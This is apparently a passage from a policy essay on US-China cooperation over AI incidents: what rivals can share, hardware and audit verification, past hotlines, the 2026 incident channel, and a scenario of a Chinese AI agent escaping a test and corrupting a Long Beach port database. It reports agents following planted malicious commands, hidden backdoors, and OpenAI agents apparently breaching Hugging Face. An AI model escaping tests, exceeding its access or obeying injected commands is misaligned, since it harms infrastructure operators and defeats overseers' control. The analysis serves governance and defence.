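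American use of Chinese models also causes suspicion. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report calls the trend a security risk, warns that removing the models later could take years, and recommends keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

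The worry is reasonable but easy to overstate. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers need not send any data to China. The remaining danger is that the model is easier to trick or contains a hidden trigger. In September 2025, US government testers found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted malicious commands as agents built on leading American models. That is a good reason to test any model before a hospital uses it, wherever it was made. A complete ban would deprive defenders of useful tools. This summer, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

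### What a rival could safely receive

Rivals can still share some things despite this distrust. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) suggest four dangers to look for. Joint work might make dangerous AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in a shared tool. They judge that rivals could more easily cooperate on shared procedures and research into verification than on shared infrastructure or tests of what models can do. They wrote in April 2025, a year before Mythos Preview, and assessed the risks of cooperation but not its benefits.

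Applied to cybersecurity, their four dangers give roughly this order, from the safest thing to share to the most dangerous:

| What a state could share | What its rival might gain | Reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Published fixes and general security advice | Almost nothing it couldn't get anyway | Share freely |
| A definition of an AI incident, report forms and contacts | Almost nothing | Share freely |
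| Signs of an attack under way | Knowledge of what the sender can detect | Share after removing clues to sources |
| Standards for protecting model weights | General methods, which also protect its own models | Share the standard, keep one's own set-up secret |
| Tests of hacking ability | A target to train towards, and ways to get more out of a model | Share basic methods, keep the hardest tasks |
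| Unpatched flaws, exploits and models without safeguards | A weapon | Withhold |

With a common definition of an incident, rival states would know which events to warn each other about. Suppose an American company's AI agent enters a clinic's network in Chengdu, reads nothing and leaves. If the US government counts only events that cause damage as incidents, it won't send a warning, and the Chinese government may later find the traces and suspect an attack. Bucknall and colleagues note that the two sides would also have to agree on who receives a report and how serious an incident must be before it is reported. Neither government would have to reveal how its models work to agree on these rules.

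The United States and China might also cooperate on standards for protecting model weights, even though this would mean helping a rival guard models such as DeepSeek's. A criminal gang that stole a strong model from either country could attack hospitals in both, and neither government could take the model back. Bucknall and colleagues suggest working together on the general design while each company keeps its actual defences secret, as countries already do with standards for encryption equipment. They also note that during the Cold War the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear launch. Sharing them helped the United States because an accident on the other side would have hurt Americans too.

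The k in Grieco's formula, which measures how much a state minds a rival gaining more than it does, suggests a limit, though. A standard that kept out criminals would also make it harder for the NSA to steal Chinese AI model weights and for Chinese intelligence to steal American ones. Either service might quietly oppose a standard strong enough to keep it out. The two governments could start with protection against gangs and dishonest employees, which both want, and each handle protection against foreign intelligence services on its own.

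Tests of hacking ability are only partly safe to share. The two countries could safely use the same basic software for running tests, because it contains no secrets about attacks. Methods for getting a model's best performance are more sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues cite the prompt "think step by step", which began as a trick for improving answers and later became part of how developers build models. A Chinese tester who learned how AISI gets the most out of GPT-6.2 Astra might be able to use the same method on a Chinese model in a real attack.

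### Checking that defences exist

Governments can check promises about defence more easily than promises about attack. A country that says it protects its hospitals has little reason to lie, because a false claim mainly harms its own patients. Some of the evidence is also visible from outside, since anyone on the internet can often see which version of a program a public web server runs. American researchers could therefore estimate how fast Chinese sites install a patch, and Chinese researchers could do the same for American sites. The two sides should agree on the method first, because scanning another country's hospitals looks much like preparing to attack them.

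Contact points are the easiest to test. Each government could send ten unannounced messages a year to the other, at all hours, and publish how many were answered within an hour. This would cost almost nothing. A poor score would be embarrassing, but it would reveal no secrets and would expose the problem before a real emergency.

Audits can check more but also reveal more, because an inspector who confirms that a data centre protects its model weights will also learn where the guards stand and which security products the company uses. To limit this, each country could have its own auditors inspect the sites and report only a grade. RAND has published a scale of five security levels for this purpose. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company then met level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. A dishonest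 auditor could report a false grade, but foreign experts could help to write the audit method and watch a few audits of less sensitive sites.

Belfield also describes a way to monitor big training runs without seeing what the AI chips are calculating. An auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an unreported run.

Hardware could in principle replace some of the inspectors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor that monitors all data going in and out. That processor could sign a statement such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computing to train" without revealing anything else about the model. If somebody opened the case, the device would erase its secret signing key and could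 no longer sign statements. The design would be public so that American and Chinese engineers could both check it for backdoors.

Nobody has built a complete version, and Petrie and colleagues expect early ones to compromise on security. The factory and supply chain would also need monitoring that satisfies both governments, which may be the hardest condition to meet. In July 2025, while American politicians wanted chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia said there were none. Buyers would find it much harder to accept a chip with an extra processor that monitors all its work, even with public blueprints, because they can't easily confirm that a chip matches its blueprint.

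### Checking that attacks don't

These methods do little to verify a promise not to attack. A chip could prove how much computing went into a model, but not whether somebody later used the model to repair a hospital's computer systems or break into them. The amount of computing used would not reveal an attack either, because GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed only $168 worth in AISI's test, far too little to stand out in a large data centre.

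Stockpiles of software flaws are hard to inspect without compromising them. A missile still works after an inspector has counted it, but an inspector who has read a description of a flaw can use it or tell the software's maker how to fix it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the general difficulty in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state has to reveal enough to show that it is keeping its word, but not so much that it becomes easier to attack. For software flaws, there may be no level of openness that meets both conditions.

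Hashes offer a partial solution. When the NSA decided to keep a flaw secret, it could write a dated description and publish only the hash. After disclosing the flaw, it would publish the description, and anyone could check that it matched the hash and see how long the agency had waited. China could do the same. Both countries could then promise, say, never to keep a flaw secret for more than a year. This would expose a state that missed the deadline for a flaw it had hashed, but not one that never published hashes for its best flaws.

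The remaining option is for states to check their own networks for violations. Suppose that a state agrees to stay out of hospital networks, and that defenders have a 20% chance each year of finding any one hidden intrusion. If the state breaks into one hospital, it will probably go undetected that year. If it breaks into ten, and the defenders' chances are independent, they have an 89% chance of finding at least one intrusion (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The promise could therefore discourage a large campaign even though it can't prevent a single break-in. The victim would still have to show who was responsible, and a government that wanted to keep the ability to attack hospitals could hire criminals to do it.

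## What have rival powers agreed before, and did it hold?

The two best-known cybersecurity agreements between rival powers both weakened within a few years. The United States and Russia set up emergency links in 2013, and the United States and China promised in 2015 to stop one kind of theft. The links carried at least one important message, and Chinese break-ins fell for a time. Some older nuclear arrangements have lasted much longer. This record makes an incident channel between Washington and Beijing look feasible, but even a channel that two presidents have announced may fail when needed.

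### Three links between Washington and Moscow

At a summit in Northern Ireland in June 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three ways for their governments to contact each other about cyberattacks. Their response teams would exchange technical signs of attacks that seemed to come from the other's territory. Officials could send urgent questions through the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. A secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. The presidents also created a working group on cyber threats.

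The nuclear centres were the most promising part because their staff already worked together every day, so they knew the message forms and would soon notice if the line failed. Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1987 to open the centres, which exchange standard messages around the clock about events such as missile launches. Under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in 12 years, or about 40 a week.

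The working group lasted less than a year, because Washington suspended it after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The link through the nuclear centres survived, and on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering with the vote. American officials later said they had seen no Russian attempt to disrupt voting on election day. But Obama had already warned Putin in person in September, and WikiLeaks went on publishing emails that Russian hackers had stolen, so it's impossible to tell whether the message changed anything.

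A hotline is most useful when two governments misunderstand each other. In 2016 the United States knew that Russia was acting deliberately, so there was little misunderstanding to clear up. An AI agent that escapes from a company's test is much closer to the problem the 2013 links were meant to solve, because the company's own government may be as surprised as the victim.

Cooperation against criminals also depended on the wider relationship between the United States and Russia. Joe Biden and Putin agreed to hold expert talks in June 2021. In January 2022 Russia arrested 14 suspected members of the REvil ransomware gang and said it had acted on American information. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and in April a Russian official said that Washington had closed the channel for talks.

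Some nuclear notifications have proved more durable. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would still announce missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Neither Russia nor the United States wants the other to mistake a test launch for an attack, however bad relations are. Warnings about AI incidents could last in the same way, provided that the channel handles only warnings and neither government treats using it as a favour.

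### The 2015 promise on commercial theft

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. They also promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with cybercrime, ministerial talks twice a year, and a hotline for requests that had stalled.

The promise was narrow and did not cover ordinary spying, such as the recent theft of records on about 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office, which American officials linked to China. Chinese hackers could still steal a jet engine's design for China's air force. They would break the promise only if they meant to give a company an advantage, which is hard to prove when the same state-owned group builds both military and civil aircraft.

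China agreed under American pressure. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on hackers and on companies that profited from their thefts. By late August, newspapers were reporting that the first sanctions on Chinese companies could come before Xi's state visit. China sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington in early September, and the two sides settled the terms over several days.

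The security firm FireEye published the best-known check on the promise, *Red Line Drawn*, in June 2016. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese government, and counted the networks they broke into each month. The count fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so something else must have started it, possibly China's military reform. Xi was punishing army officers for corruption, which probably discouraged those who hacked companies for private income. At the end of 2015 the army also moved its scattered hacking units into a new Strategic Support Force, where commanders could control them more closely. This explanation fits the early start and would also explain a fall outside the United States. FireEye's count included 25 other countries to which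 China had promised nothing in 2014.

The timing is also consistent with American pressure, because prosecutors charged the five officers just before the decline began. The hackers may also have become harder to detect, since FireEye could count only the break-ins it knew about and described the remaining groups as more focused and still successful. The agreement most likely reinforced a decline that reform and American pressure had started.

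China did not stop completely, even at first. The security firm CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies since the agreement, starting the day after the announcement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was now breaking the agreement, though he accepted that the number of attacks had fallen sharply after 2015. A month later, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets in a campaign for China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

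By then Washington was putting tariffs on Chinese goods for many other reasons, so China had less to gain from keeping the promise. The agreement seems to have worked best when China risked losing something it wanted by breaking it, such as a successful state visit or freedom from sanctions for its companies. The incident channel could weaken for the same reason, because the two governments agreed on it during a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

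The 2015 promise was easier for outsiders to check than a promise to warn would be. Security companies could investigate break-ins and publish a monthly count, even though neither government had agreed to inspections. Nobody can count the warnings a government failed to send unless the victims find the intruders themselves.

### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had emergency telephone links since 1998, when they agreed to connect their presidents. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. Bill Clinton said the bombing was a mistake, but President Jiang Zemin would not take his calls for about a week. Lim and Kok cite this failure as a reason to doubt the new AI channel.

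American officials also struggled to reach their Chinese counterparts in later crises. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, killing the fighter's pilot, and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone with authority. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, complained that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

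This silence has two common explanations. Chinese officials may be unable to speak until the leadership has settled its position, which can take days. Some Chinese strategists also think a reliable hotline would encourage American sailors and pilots to take more risks near China's coast, much as a seat belt might lead a driver to go faster. Refusing a call is also a way to express anger with few consequences.

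The seat-belt argument is weaker for AI accidents. China has its own frontier developers, and if one of their agents broke into an American network, China might be the country that urgently needs someone to answer. The delay while leaders agree on a position is the more serious problem. An AI agent can do a lot of damage in that time, so the staff who run a channel for AI incidents must be able to reply without asking a president.

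The US and Chinese militaries are trying to improve their own links, and in September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, though China's one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An AI accident at a port could easily become a military matter, so the staff of the two channels should at least know how to contact each other.

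### The AI talks, from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and set no date for another round. That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this agreement in their published accounts of the meeting, which gave it more weight than a statement by one leader.

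Lim and Kok report that when Donald Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed a regular AI dialogue but did not make it official. The Hugging Face incident followed in July. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing most wanted to discuss them. China's public account mentioned AI but not the proposal.

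Trump and Xi accepted the idea within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Each government published its own English text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Whether the dialogue exists yet | The countries "established" it | They agree on its "establishment" |
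| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency link | A channel "for SI incidents" | A channel "for AI incidents" |

The change from "by" to "in" matters little, although the American version would allow an earlier meeting. The two names for the technology could cause more trouble. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but China's text kept "AI". The administration uses its term for all AI, so the two texts should cover the same events. However, most researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people. A Chinese official who read the American text that way might think an ordinary AI agent breaking into a port was not an "SI incident" and didn't need a warning.

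Both texts agree on one important detail. The governments had only agreed "to establish" the emergency channel, so they still had to build it.

The United States and China also seem to want different things from the new arrangement. On 28 September a reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, that it looked more like the narrow American approach than China's broader one. Guo answered that the UN should remain the main forum for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported the talks but repeated his objection to global governance. The two governments can exchange warnings despite this disagreement, as long as neither tries to settle it through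 the channel.

### Did the November session happen?

The details were supposed to come in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, says there had been too little time in September to settle them. It called for the next round to define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, and to decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also called for consequences for a government that failed to report, which would go further than anything Washington had proposed in public.

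Bessent described the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control of the technology. China's published summary of the September agreement had listed neither subject. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the governments still had not announced a separate date.

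Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The main AI result was an agreement on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but there was no public definition of them. Euronews reports in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that Trump warned regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control.

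The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI. In the same interview, he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An AI agent that jams a port's radar for an hour might fall under the first phrase but not the second. AsiaOne's report relies on Bessent's account alone, so the agreement looks weaker than the Lima promise on nuclear weapons, which both governments wrote down.

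There is no public sign that a separate November session of the AI dialogue took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri was still discussing in the Chinese news outlet Caixin what the two countries should talk about next, and a caption beside his article described the dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a meeting or a result since. They may have met quietly, or they may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. They have not published the rules that would make the channel usable. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

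### What the channel still lacks

American officials have described the events that deserve a warning in three ways. Bessent's September proposal covered threats to national security, the White House text covered "SI incidents", and Bessent's November speech covered "serious incidents". A chatbot that gives somebody dangerous medical advice would count only as an "SI incident". If the threshold is too low, duty officers will get too many reports and may miss the important one. If it covers only large-scale damage, the warning will come too late to prevent it.

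A better test would be whether an AI system has entered a network in the other country without permission and could still be active or have left something behind. Staff can usually answer that within an hour, without knowing the cost of the damage or whether anyone intended it.

EconoTimes notes that nobody has said who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

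Washington and Moscow addressed a similar problem in 1971 by promising to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might cause a nuclear explosion. The weapon's owner also had to make every effort to render it harmless. An AI version could require the developer's government to have the agent switched off, send a first message within an hour and answer follow-up questions. The victim's government would have to acknowledge the message within minutes, even if only with "received".

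The largest gap concerns companies, which hold the logs and can shut the systems down. In the Hugging Face case, 24 days passed between the first alert at OpenAI and the public disclosure. While OpenAI's staff misjudged the alert, even a perfect hotline between Washington and Beijing would have been no use, because neither government would have known there was anything to report. Stanciuc mentions a Nikkei report that American officials planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, but the September texts give companies no role. Before a hotline could help in such cases, each government would need to require developers to report incidents to it within about an hour. Abiri also wants the talks to turn to developers, particularly what they must do before releasing a system.

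Specialists support the channel but disagree about how much it would achieve. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it could become the first American-Chinese arrangement specifically for AI crises. Sun wants named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore agrees that the channel is easily achievable, but questions whether the two governments will use it effectively and expects it to do little to slow their competition. Harjani's doubt is reasonable, but a shared channel for emergencies would be useful even if the two countries go on competing.

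Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* for regular contact between the United States and China before an emergency. The experience of the nuclear centres supports their argument, since staff there had years of practice, while the presidents' hotline sat idle between crises. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests, according to EconoTimes, that the two countries could begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information. Weekly reports of minor incidents would give duty officers practice.

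### An AI agent stops a port

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent in Hangzhou, and the agent escapes from the test. It finds a flaw in the software that controls where cranes at the Port of Long Beach in California put each container, and it corrupts the software's database while trying to copy it. The cranes stop at 2 a.m. in California, which is 6 p.m. in China.

American officials would have reason to suspect an attack. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that hid in American infrastructure, showed that China might prepare to disrupt such systems, and most of the large cranes in American ports come from one Chinese manufacturer. An attack could also do serious damage. In November 2023, a break-in at the port operator DP World halted work at four Australian ports for about three days and left some 30,000 containers waiting.

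Used well, the channel shortens the crisis to a few hours. An engineer in Hangzhou notices strange traffic at 2:20 California time, shuts down the agent and calls a government duty officer, as Chinese rules require in this example. At 3:10 the officer sends Washington a standard form listing the internet addresses the agent used, the three accounts it created at the port, the time it stopped and the engineer's telephone number. It doesn't cover blame. The American officer replies at 3:15 and forwards the details to the port.

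The port's technicians find the three accounts at the locations given in the form and close them. They also search for other intruders, because the message could be honest but incomplete, or could reveal one way in to hide another. By the afternoon they have restored the database and the cranes are moving. China sends a fuller report the next day, and the two governments argue about compensation through their embassies.

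**Handled badly**, the same accident escalates. The engineer's manager decides the alert is harmless and lets the test continue, as happened at OpenAI. The agent reaches a second terminal. At five in the morning, an American official calls Beijing, where the duty officer sees who is calling but has no authority to speak and doesn't answer. By noon, investigators have traced the traffic to rented servers in China. The White House orders the military to disable those servers, which also run a Chinese shipping company's booking system, and Beijing sees this as an American attack on its ports.

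When China finally explains that the first intrusion was an accident, few people in Washington believe it. An American official then gives the message to a newspaper as proof of Chinese guilt, so China has good reason to say nothing the next time a Chinese agent escapes.

An unreliable warning channel can be worse than none. Suppose American officials initially see a 40% chance that an incident is an accident and a 60% chance that it is an attack. They believe China would send a warning after 80% of accidents and a false one after 20% of attacks. If a warning arrives, their estimate of the chance of an accident rises to 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%. If none arrives, it falls to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.48), or about 14%. Without a channel, it would have stayed at 40%.

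These percentages are invented, but the danger of misreading silence is real. Once officials expect a warning, they will treat its absence as evidence of an attack, even if the real cause is that a manager in Hangzhou ignored an alert. If Chinese companies reported so rarely that only 20% of accidents led to a warning, the estimate after silence should be 40%, but officials in Washington could only work that out if they knew how rarely the companies reported. Regular drills that include the companies would give both governments a realistic idea of how often the other's warnings get through.
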